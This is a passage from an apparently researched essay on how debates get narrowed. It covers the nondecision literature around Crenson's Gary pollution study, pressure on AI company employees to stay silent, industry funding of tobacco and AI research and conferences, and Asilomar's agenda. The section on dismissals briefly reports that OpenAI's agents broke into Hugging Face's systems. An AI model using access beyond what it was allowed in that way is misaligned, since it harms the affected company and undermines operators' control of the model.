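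Senders showed only about two-thirds of the balls drawn when they were allowed to show them all. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed but picked the best ones, so requiring them to show the maximum number would have changed almost nothing in those sessions.

Receivers became warier when senders had more choice, but not wary enough. After seeing a single ball with the best letter, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. A yellow urn produces at least one such ball in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so receivers would have learned almost nothing from the ball if every sender had shown their best one. Some senders held back, which made the ball somewhat more informative. Allowing for this, Farina and colleagues estimated that receivers should have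 marked down equally good-looking messages by about 26 percentage points when senders had 50 balls to choose from, but they marked them down by 17. When senders could show three balls, the corresponding figures were 43 and 28.

Selection can even be informative if the listener expects it. If the best three balls out of ten are poor, the urn is probably yellow. In the urn experiment, senders' messages carried more information when they chose three balls from ten than when they had only three. The benefit disappeared when they had 50 balls, because almost any sender could then find three good ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) showed mathematically that anticipated selection can make evidence more informative for some patterns of random error, including the bell curve.

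Senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. When they could show three of 50 balls, about 17% of them avoided showing misleadingly good balls from a yellow urn, even though this cost them money. A company's communications department is unlikely to be as honest. Farina and colleagues also told receivers how many balls the sender had seen, but conference audiences rarely know how many studies the organisers could have chosen from. Both differences suggest that real audiences are easier to mislead than these students were.

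Listeners who become more suspicious may distrust the wrong people. *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, by O'Connor and Weatherall, describes simulations in which people give less weight to evidence from those who disagree with them. This is a natural precaution against propaganda, but in the simulations it often split the group into camps that stopped learning from each other, even when everyone reported their evidence honestly.

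## How issues are kept from being raised

A councillor in a steel town may decide not to mention the smoke because the steelworks employs half the voters. Nobody at the steelworks has threatened anyone, and the council's minutes will show no dispute. Political scientists call this acting on an anticipated reaction, which means dropping a subject because raising it seems likely to have bad consequences. The mayor of New Haven and the rural school administrators described by Bachrach and Baratz both behaved this way.

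Keeping quiet can be sensible. Suppose an employee with $2 million in company shares sees a 5% chance of losing them for speaking publicly about a risk. The employee bears all of the expected loss of $100,000, while most of the benefit of a safer product goes to strangers. The company may never have intended to take the shares, but as long as everyone stays quiet, nobody finds out whether 5% was the right figure, so the fear can persist even if it is mistaken.

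### Dirty air in Gary

The political scientist Matthew Crenson made the best-known attempt to measure this effect in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He asked why some American cities had made an issue of their dirty air years before other cities whose air was just as dirty.

Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, had similarly polluted air, although Gary had well over twice as many people. East Chicago passed rules to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, whereas Gary had U.S. Steel, which had built the town and was responsible for its prosperity.

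In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel's reputation for power alone kept air pollution from coming up as an issue in Gary for many years. Later attempts to raise it failed, and when the city finally wrote pollution rules, the company's presumed wishes shaped them. U.S. Steel hardly took part in any of this. One local activist complained that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing, so there was never a fight to win. Crenson concluded that the company's inaction probably mattered more than its actions.

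Crenson then looked for the same pattern in 51 cities, using interviews with local leaders to gauge how far air pollution had become a political issue and how much influence people there thought industry had. Differences in how dirty the air was explained only part of the variation. Pollution tended to get less political attention where industry had a reputation for power. The same was true where a strong party organisation ran the city. Crenson argued that this was because clean air benefits everyone a little, whereas a party machine prefers favours it can hand to particular supporters.

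Reputation is the right thing to measure if the theory is correct, because people who anticipate a reaction act on what they believe. But causation could also run the other way, with leaders inferring that industry was powerful because their city had done nothing about its smoke. The comparison between Gary and East Chicago is also hard to interpret, because the towns differed in size and Gary had both a dominant company and a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had neither.

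### Can anyone study something that did not happen?

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, doubted that research of this kind could succeed. He argued that researchers would struggle to get the data, and that the data they could get would not show who had power. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves conceded in a 1970 book that questioning the people involved was little use, since some would be unaware of what had happened and others would want to hide it.

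The same book stretched the concept by defining a non-decision very broadly, as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. Wolfinger pointed out that this seems to count every victory over a challenger as a non-decision. The book's examples from Baltimore included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and the main business association's support for racial integration.

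Politicians and businessmen also anticipate the reactions of other groups. Wolfinger had watched New Haven's mayor closely and reported that he worried constantly about the next election, so the mayor was guessing at the reactions of voters as well as businessmen. In Seattle, another researcher had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to say so publicly, and the proposal was defeated. If people's frightened silence is evidence that someone else has power over them, then someone else had power over these businessmen.

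People who are neither afraid nor content may also keep quiet. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that it can be rational to leave a campaign to others because one more person makes little difference to its success. This could explain much of the silence in a polluted town.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions mixes covert control, in which somebody deliberately keeps an issue from being raised, with the mobilisation of bias, in which an institution's habits have that effect. Those habits may not favour the people in charge. Debnam accepted that one could legitimately ask why a city failed to act, but held that the answer concerns power only if someone intended the inaction. By that test, U.S. Steel's reputation would not count as power unless the company meant to benefit from it. Debnam found Crenson's study of the 51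 cities ingenious but complained that it reduced them to "little more than statistical artifacts".

Intent seems too strict a test of whether public debate is distorted. The people of Gary breathed the same air whether or not U.S. Steel meant to keep them from raising the issue. Intent is a reasonable test for deciding whom to blame, and it also matters for choosing remedies, because banning threats would not remove fear that arose without them.

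The main reply to Wolfinger is that a researcher can compare similar places. Lukes defended Crenson on these grounds, arguing that most people would rather not be poisoned and that East Chicago shows what a neighbouring town with the same problem did about it. But this method depends on how similar the places really are. After the Second World War, New Jersey built a much stronger system of air pollution control than Ohio, which had been a pioneer in the field, although both states were heavily industrialised and worried about staying competitive. *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski, 2025) examines the part that each state's inherited institutions played in this difference, which could easily be blamed on Ohio's industry.

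Another reply is that evidence sometimes turns up later. *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), an article on an Indiana state history blog, draws on old newspapers from the industrial district around Gary. It quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official there in the late 1960s, who complained that sometimes a company had only to call a councillor or city hall and mention that it could move its operation, and the pollution policy would go unenforced. In the 1990s, lawsuits produced far more evidence of this type by forcing American tobacco companies to release their internal papers.

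Weigand's complaint poses a problem for both sides of the dispute. If a newspaper archive can reveal pressure that left no trace in a council vote, Wolfinger was too pessimistic about detecting it. But phone calls are acts, so the complaint also suggests that quiet threats produced some of the effects attributed to reputation. The complaint concerns the enforcement of existing policies and does not show that U.S. Steel made such calls.

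### Contracts, subpoenas and dismissals in AI

Some of the pressure on AI workers to stay silent is written into contracts. In May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make such a promise for life, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the technology news site The Information reports that it has since removed the policy.

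Kokotajlo's stake in OpenAI was 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded in Berlin. The collection also cites a post on the forum LessWrong saying that OpenAI's exit terms had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five were publicly confirmed as released. The terms show that OpenAI made it expensive for former employees to criticize the company, but we can't tell from them how many had any criticism to make.

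In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Some also said they feared retaliation, in a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*.

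AI companies have sent legal demands to outside critics. In 2025 AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and one of them, which The Information does not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter. The same year OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, on several non-profits that had criticised it. AIWI considers the subpoenas an attempt to deter disclosure. They arose from OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, and the company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the critics. A subpoena can serve a real purpose in a lawsuit and still frighten a small charity that has to pay a lawyer to answer it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticised the subpoenas on X and said that doing so might put his whole career at risk. His post is good evidence that staff expect criticism to harm their careers, and that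 some speak up anyway.

OpenAI has also looked for the people who talk to reporters. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that the company's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information that appeared in news stories.

Dismissals are harder to interpret. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three denied misconduct and said the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired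 them for raising safety concerns.

Balesni says OpenAI gave a different reason, that it had lost trust because of too much talking to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, includes this account. Korbak had been a contact for outside evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Even if OpenAI's account is right, staff who talk to outsiders as part of their job may now be unsure what contact is allowed. But the claim that colleagues have gone quiet comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, who have an interest in the matter, and nobody has published a count of the concerns staff raised before and after the firings.

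### What the law protects

California already protected employees who reported lawbreaking to a government agency or inside their company, as the legal research group LawAI noted in comments on a report about AI policy. The signatories of the 2024 letter objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first American state law with whistleblower protections specifically for AI. It covers reports of certain catastrophic dangers even if no one has broken another law. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The law now mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have no claim under it. Congress has considered a federal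 AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Sayidali and colleagues urge Congress to widen the current proposals.

These whistleblower laws protect disclosures only to particular audiences. After the OpenAI firings, Charlie Bullock of LawAI explained that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to the press or private third parties. He thought that disclosures to outside AI safety organisations probably should not be protected (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). There is a case for this, since such protection could let an employee hand trade secrets to anyone who claimed an interest in safety. But an employee who wants to raise a risk at a conference or on a talk show gets little help from whistleblower law, however well it works for reports to regulators.

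The protected routes can also be unattractive. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's internal channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against a complaint. An employer can also usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case and that everyone still at the company can see this.

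### Measuring self-censorship

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The title mentions only safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who once let a colleague's inflated benchmark score pass would count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than researchers at leading laboratories, and without answers to the same question from, say, bankers or nurses, we can't tell whether AI is unusual.

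AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that fits the question better. Only employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take it. The questions cover which concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their employers evaluate what they report. The core questions take five minutes, an optional extension takes ten, and respondents do not have to name their employer. AIWI screens out impostors partly through how it recruits people and partly with trivia that only insiders would know. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This conflict is hard to avoid, because respondents feel less anonymous when an organiser does more to check that they are genuine.

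Research interviews have the same problem. *Going public* (2023), a study of how commercial AI laboratories involve the public in their work, warned that many of its interviewees may have held back details, even though the researchers offered to remove identifying material.

One way to address this problem is to ask the same people twice, in different ways. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) reports a study in a management consulting firm where employees first filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. This gap partly answers Wolfinger, because it is evidence of concerns where a survey alone would have shown contentment. The gap may overstate concealment, because people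 can sincerely like their job and still have complaints about it. Employees also softened what they told the interviewer, so some concerns probably went unspoken.

Company documents make it easier to count how many companies stay silent about risk, but the reasons for the silence are still hard to establish. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Some may fear the reaction of investors or regulators, while others may not have thought about the subject. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks, which is evidence against the idea that the companies selling the technology are the quietest about its dangers.

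### Fears that reached the public anyway

People have spoken out more about AI than they did in Gary. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he publicly accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

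Many other insiders speak out only anonymously. AIWI describes six named whistleblowers, whose cases unfolded over several years, and sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. All six named cases led to some change at the company involved. These outcomes are a poor guide to what future whistleblowers can expect, because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and complaints that achieve nothing are less likely to become known.

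The largest disclosure of this kind came in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Employees were openly debating whether to keep such models internal or stop training new ones. Anthropic's alignment lead had also written on X, under his own name, that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. These disclosures count against any simple claim that AI companies have kept the issue from being raised.

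Yet the public learned of the internal debate from a reporter's unnamed sources, some of whom feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their anonymity is weak evidence that they were afraid to speak openly, since they may have been following a confidentiality agreement or the usual custom when talking to the press. But it limits how others can use the information, because a legislator can't call an unnamed researcher to a hearing and a conference organiser can't put one on a panel opposite the chief executive.

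## Who pays for conferences and research

Someone has to pay for a scientific conference's room, the speakers' travel and often the research they present. A company that pays for all three can buy what looks like scientific opinion. It picks a topic, pays people to speak on it, publishes the talks as a book or a special issue of a journal, and then cites the publication to officials and reporters. Tobacco companies did all of this with second-hand smoke. Researchers know far more about their methods than about those of most industries because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal papers public.

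### The symposia on second-hand smoke

In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the American tobacco industry's trade association on public concern about passive smoking. It wrote that the long-run "antidote" was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking did no harm. Ten years later Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive". Bero quotes both documents in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency.

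Reports of 11 symposia on passive smoking came out between 1965 and 1993, six as special issues of medical journals and five as books. Tobacco companies or their affiliates had sponsored six of the symposia, and the reports of two of these did not mention the sponsorship. None of the 11 reports went through peer review. The industry also paid scientific consultants to organise and attend such meetings.

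In 1994 Bero, Galbraith and Rennie compared 297 symposium articles with a random sample of 100 journal articles on passive smoking:

| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the industry that tobacco is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Assessed the health effects of passive smoking | 22% | 49% |
| Had authors affiliated with the tobacco industry | 35% | 6% |
| Disclosed who had paid for the work | 22% | 60% |
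| Reviewed existing research | 41% | 10% |

Some of these symposia had no industry sponsor, so the table compares symposia with journals, not sponsored meetings with independent ones. If every article by an industry-affiliated author took the industry's side, then about 17% of the remaining symposium articles did too, compared with 15% of the remaining journal articles. On that assumption, almost the whole difference in conclusions could arise without anyone changing their mind, because a larger share of the symposium articles had industry-affiliated authors.

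The topics of the symposium articles matter as much as their conclusions. Fewer than a quarter of the articles assessed how passive smoking affects health, so someone who read all the proceedings could have learned a lot about indoor air but little about disease.

Critics then cited the proceedings in submissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had asked for comments on its draft assessment of second-hand smoke. Of the 107 submissions, 69 called the draft's conclusions invalid, and 49 of those came from people affiliated with the tobacco industry. They backed their criticisms with a selection of work that had not been peer reviewed, especially symposium articles.

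The agency still classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992. Bero thinks the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report, but accepts that some of the criticisms were valid and that the revisions improved it. The symposia may therefore have helped delay the report, but it is hard to say by how much, because they were only one source of the objections the agency had to answer.

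A company can gain a role in a conference that someone else proposed. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a history of Philip Morris's dealings with the Chulabhorn Research Institute in Bangkok, describes a January 1999 meeting at which the institute asked the company to help with a half-day workshop on indoor air quality. The workshop became a symposium within a large scientific congress that December, and a Philip Morris scientist co-chaired the symposium. A few months before the institute's request, a legal settlement with American states had ordered three of the tobacco industry's research bodies to dissolve, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts, but the companies could still take part in conferences organized by others.

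### Reviews that reached opposite conclusions

Officials and doctors seldom have time to read every study, so they rely on review articles that summarise a field. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking to see what distinguished those that found no harm. They tested each review's quality, topic, year, peer-review status and author affiliation, and found that only affiliation with the tobacco industry made a clear difference.

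The odds of finding passive smoking harmless were about 88 times higher for reviews with industry backing than for independent reviews. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if an independent review had a 10% chance of finding no harm, odds 88 times higher would raise that chance to about 91%. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 16 to 477), but even the bottom of that range would raise the chance to about 65%.

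The result for quality is much less certain. Barnes and Bero found no link between a review's quality and its conclusion, but their confidence interval ran from less than 0.1 to 67.5, wide enough to hide a large effect in either direction. In an earlier comparison of original research, they found that symposium articles were lower in quality than peer-reviewed ones, regardless of who paid for them.

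### Paying for the question

Sponsors can also influence which questions researchers study. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Scientific advisers reviewed some of the projects it funded, and 70% of these dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The centre's board of tobacco executives reviewed the rest. Almost two-thirds of the board's projects concerned second-hand smoke, but most of those measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not whether it made them ill.

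Bero suggests that the companies wanted data to support their claim that exposure was too low to matter. Six researchers with grants from the centre later testified at government hearings, and all supported the industry's position. A congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated data in one of the centre's studies. Most of this strategy needed no fraud, however. *The Science for Profit Model*, a general account of how corporations influence science, notes that companies can fund research that is methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees a "safe" answer.

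The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 studies of corporate influence on research agendas. Nineteen showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. Food companies, for example, typically fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than whole diets. Seven of the 36 studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries to describe how companies spread their research agendas to people outside the industry through conferences and committees.

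Studies that ask researchers whether this affects them give less clear results. In the other ten studies, researchers disagreed about how far industry should shape research agendas, and those who accepted industry money tended to be more comfortable with its influence. Taking the money may have made them more comfortable, or people who were already comfortable may have been more willing to take it.

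Researchers disagree about whether universities' agendas have shifted much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides and finds the same two weaknesses in all of them. They rely on case studies or on interviews and surveys, and researchers may not notice what influences their choice of subject. They also look only for direct links between a researcher and a company. A scientist with no company money may still work on a question that company money made popular, as happened with the heart drugs that Holman and Bruner used to illustrate industrial selection.

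### Who sponsors computing conferences

Computer science researchers often prefer to publish at conferences rather than in journals, so a company that sponsors a conference helps fund a venue where research is published. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, counted 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. About 98% of the conferences had a corporate sponsor at some point. Fewer than 20% of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships.

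Sponsors are more interested in some subjects than others. Conferences on machine learning and computer vision gained large numbers of sponsors after 2015, and one computer vision conference had more than 100 in 2017. At conferences on the theory of computation, the number of sponsors per meeting did not grow significantly. Sponsorship across the whole field fell somewhat after 2020, possibly because the pandemic moved meetings online and companies got less for their money.

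Wang counted the number of sponsorships, not their dollar value, and did not examine whether they affected what anyone presented. Simply comparing heavily and lightly sponsored conferences would not settle that, because the two groups probably differ for other reasons. Wang found a moderate correlation (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement) between conferences' rankings by sponsorship and by academic impact. Companies seem to choose conferences that are already influential, and those would differ from the rest even without sponsors.

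Debate over whether sponsorship compromises AI research has centred on FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where researchers present work on the harms of algorithms. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with tobacco companies, reports that Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two of them each. In 2022, Young, Katell and Krafft examined sponsorship and affiliation at the conference. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as showing that many organisers and participants at FAccT and similar conferences had ties to the sponsoring companies and drew salaries from them.

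Some participants were uneasy about industry's role in the conference. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one respondent wanted the conference to be more careful about giving key positions to researchers from large companies. Another said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes academics and companies as dependent on each other. Academics build careers on the companies' failings, while the companies gain legitimacy by engaging with their critics, sometimes at sponsored cocktail parties after the sessions. It also argues that sponsorship discourages ethics groups from pressing for larger changes. These are the impressions of people close to the conference, and they don't show which papers went unwritten.

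FAccT nevertheless continued to publish attacks on its sponsors' industry. At its 2026 meeting in Montreal, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms by which AI companies and governments allow industry to capture regulation, and they named FAccT itself among the venues that depend on company money. A tobacco symposium of the 1980s would probably not have published the equivalent. FAccT's publication of such work counts against the idea that sponsors can keep hostile work off the programme, but it does not show whether they influence the much larger number of papers that attack nobody.

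The debate over competition law offers a closer parallel to the tobacco symposia. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Google planned and sponsored a conference to influence policymakers, as part of its executives' effort to change the conversation about antitrust. The plan included inviting a "token Google critic, capable of giving some semblance of balance", so policymakers in the audience would have heard the opposing side from a critic Google had picked.

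### Company money in AI papers

Researchers often thank their funders at the end of a paper, and these acknowledgements are another way to trace company money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses them to classify 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022.

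These figures are a lower bound on the industry's role. Company researchers do not usually acknowledge their employer as a funder, so a paper written entirely inside Google could be counted as having no funding. The database also did not include NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, which had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year since 2015.

Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers that acknowledged no funding. Company-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Gnewuch and Ruas see a risk of insularity in this, though researchers who work on the same large models would have good reason to cite one another regardless of who funded them.

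### Who studies AI's risks

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* looks directly at research on risk. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers credited each institution only for its share of the authors.

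By this count, the companies produced about 30% of the papers but received about 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind alone received more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any university. The companies mostly studied how to align models with their developers' intentions and how to test them, usually before release. Universities did most of the research on bias and ethics.

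Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes risks that arise once people use a system, such as bad medical or financial advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright violations. Only 4% of company papers matched, which the researchers describe as severe neglect.

But the figure for universities was only 6%. If the companies had matched that share, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. Most of the shortfall was in a few subjects. Universities devoted about three times as large a share of their papers to misinformation as the companies did, and more than twice as large a share to medical settings. The shares for persuasion and similar behavioural risks were nearly equal. The companies devoted twice as large a share to hallucinations and other inaccuracies, perhaps because customers notice a product's mistakes. They also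 devoted more of their research to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with the universities' 12%.

The search was also crude. Its medical category looked for words such as "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could easily miss a paper about patients or diagnoses. An AI model sorted the papers into safety categories. The dataset left out an OpenAI alignment paper with some 13,000 citations, so it understates the companies' influence. Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what companies study or know about a risk. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may have been holding work back for competitive reasons.

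### Did the money make the difference?

Companies may simply fund people who already agree with them. Barnes and Bero allowed for the quality and subject of each review, but not for what its author had believed before taking the industry's money. The same problem affects research on sugary drinks. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* cites a comparison in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect on weight or diabetes, while nearly all independent ones did. It also argues that even small gifts can bias researchers, who may unconsciously want to return a favour. If so, money can affect people who did not already agree with the company.

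Better evidence exists for one tobacco study. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published influential research from Japan linking passive smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded by paying for a new Japanese study to support their argument that Hirayama had misclassified some smokers as non-smokers. A law firm managed the project, an industry scientist supervised it, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. E. Yano, one of the project's original Japanese investigators, had kept the data. According to Bero, Yano later found that the published analysis had left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that using all the data changed the conclusion.

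This comparison is unusually informative because both analyses used the same study. The difference must therefore come from what happened to the data afterwards, not from the choice of topic or of people to examine. Such comparisons are rare because they are possible only when someone outside the company's control has kept the records.

The choice of remedy depends on whether sponsors' money changes speakers' minds or only determines who gets to speak. A rule against paying for favourable conclusions would not stop a sponsor from inviting people who reached those conclusions on their own.

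Companies may lead AI research simply because they have the models, the data and the computers. After adjusting for subject, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper. But they did not adjust for computing power, so the difference could come from companies using money to steer the field or just from their running experiments no university can afford.

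A count of papers also can't easily separate companies from universities. Birhane and colleagues draw on work by Meredith Whittaker, who described scholars with two jobs taking a company salary but publishing under a university's name. Whittaker also argued that the companies control the tools and software of AI research so completely that "they make the water in which AI research swims".

Companies' greater resources would explain the citations without anyone having tried to influence the debate, but they also give companies control over which questions outsiders can answer. The companies hold the records of how people use their systems, so independent researchers mostly have to work from published incidents and a few collections of old conversations. This may be why universities, too, publish so little about risks in everyday use. A company can prevent a study by keeping its records private,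 without refusing anyone a grant or a place on a panel. It may keep them private for ordinary reasons, including its users' privacy and the risk of lawsuits.

Wang's yearly records of which companies sponsored each conference could support a stronger test of the effect of sponsorship itself. Researchers could compare the share of papers on a product's harms before and after its maker started or stopped paying, and check for the same change at similar conferences whose sponsors did not change. This would remove the fixed differences between prestigious and obscure conferences. The comparison could still mislead if companies left because they disliked where a conference was already heading, so researchers would need to find sponsors that withdrew for unrelated reasons, such as a budget cut or bankruptcy.

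## Who is invited to speak at summits and official meetings

In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The meeting is still a famous example of researchers restraining their own field. It is also a useful comparison when companies are suspected of controlling debates, because scientists organised it and they too kept much of the subject off the agenda.

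### What Asilomar left out

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking for a voluntary pause on two types of experiment and for a meeting about possible biological hazards. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the three working groups that then prepared for the meeting. They dealt with plasmids (pieces of DNA that bacteria can exchange), animal viruses, and DNA from organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Questions about what might escape from a laboratory fit easily into this division of work, but none of the three topics covered who should decide whether the research went ahead.

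The Asilomar Conference was by invitation only. According to the encyclopaedia article *Asilomar Conference*, sixteen of the 153 participants were journalists, four were lawyers and the rest were scientists, mostly American molecular biologists. Nobody represented ethics, ecology, epidemiology or public-interest groups. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* also mentions participants from companies and government agencies, who may have been scientists employed there.

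The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting ruled out biological weapons as a topic. They knew that many delegates were worried about biological warfare but expected the subject to provoke alarmist reactions, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). They said the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. This was a poor reason, because the convention did not come into force until 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have helped the delegates understand the threat, but he wasn't there, as Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

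The meeting also left out the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, said it focused "on the means, not the ends".

An earlier meeting provides some evidence of what another convener might have produced. In 1971 Berg presented his planned experiments at a summer school in Sicily, where about a hundred students chose the topics for the evening discussions. Some eighty people came to the session on genetic engineering and argued until midnight about whether anyone should do it at all. Berg would rather have discussed health hazards but, as the writer John Lear put it, "couldn't get a word in edgewise". Cobb, who retells the story, found two factual errors by Lear, so the details may be unreliable. But it seems that the students, choosing their own topic, discussed ethics, while Berg's committee kept to safety four years later.

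The committee's choice was still reasonable given what the delegates could usefully settle. They knew about laboratory hazards, and in four days they worked out safety protocols that researchers could use. But the agenda fell well short of covering the public's worries, which went beyond laboratory hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how people often took recombinant DNA research for the start of a programme to redesign human beings, although the researchers were working with microorganisms and had quite different motives.

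The scientists at Asilomar had their own interest in keeping control of their research. Connecticut Public (2025) reports that lawyers there warned them that if they did not take the lead, people less well informed and less sympathetic to their enthusiasm would step in.

Questions kept out of the Asilomar meeting still entered politics. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, calls the agreement reached there difficult and commendable, but describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and court cases that followed. An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted is more critical of the legacy, arguing that Asilomar's lasting influence was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may win the public's acquiescence.

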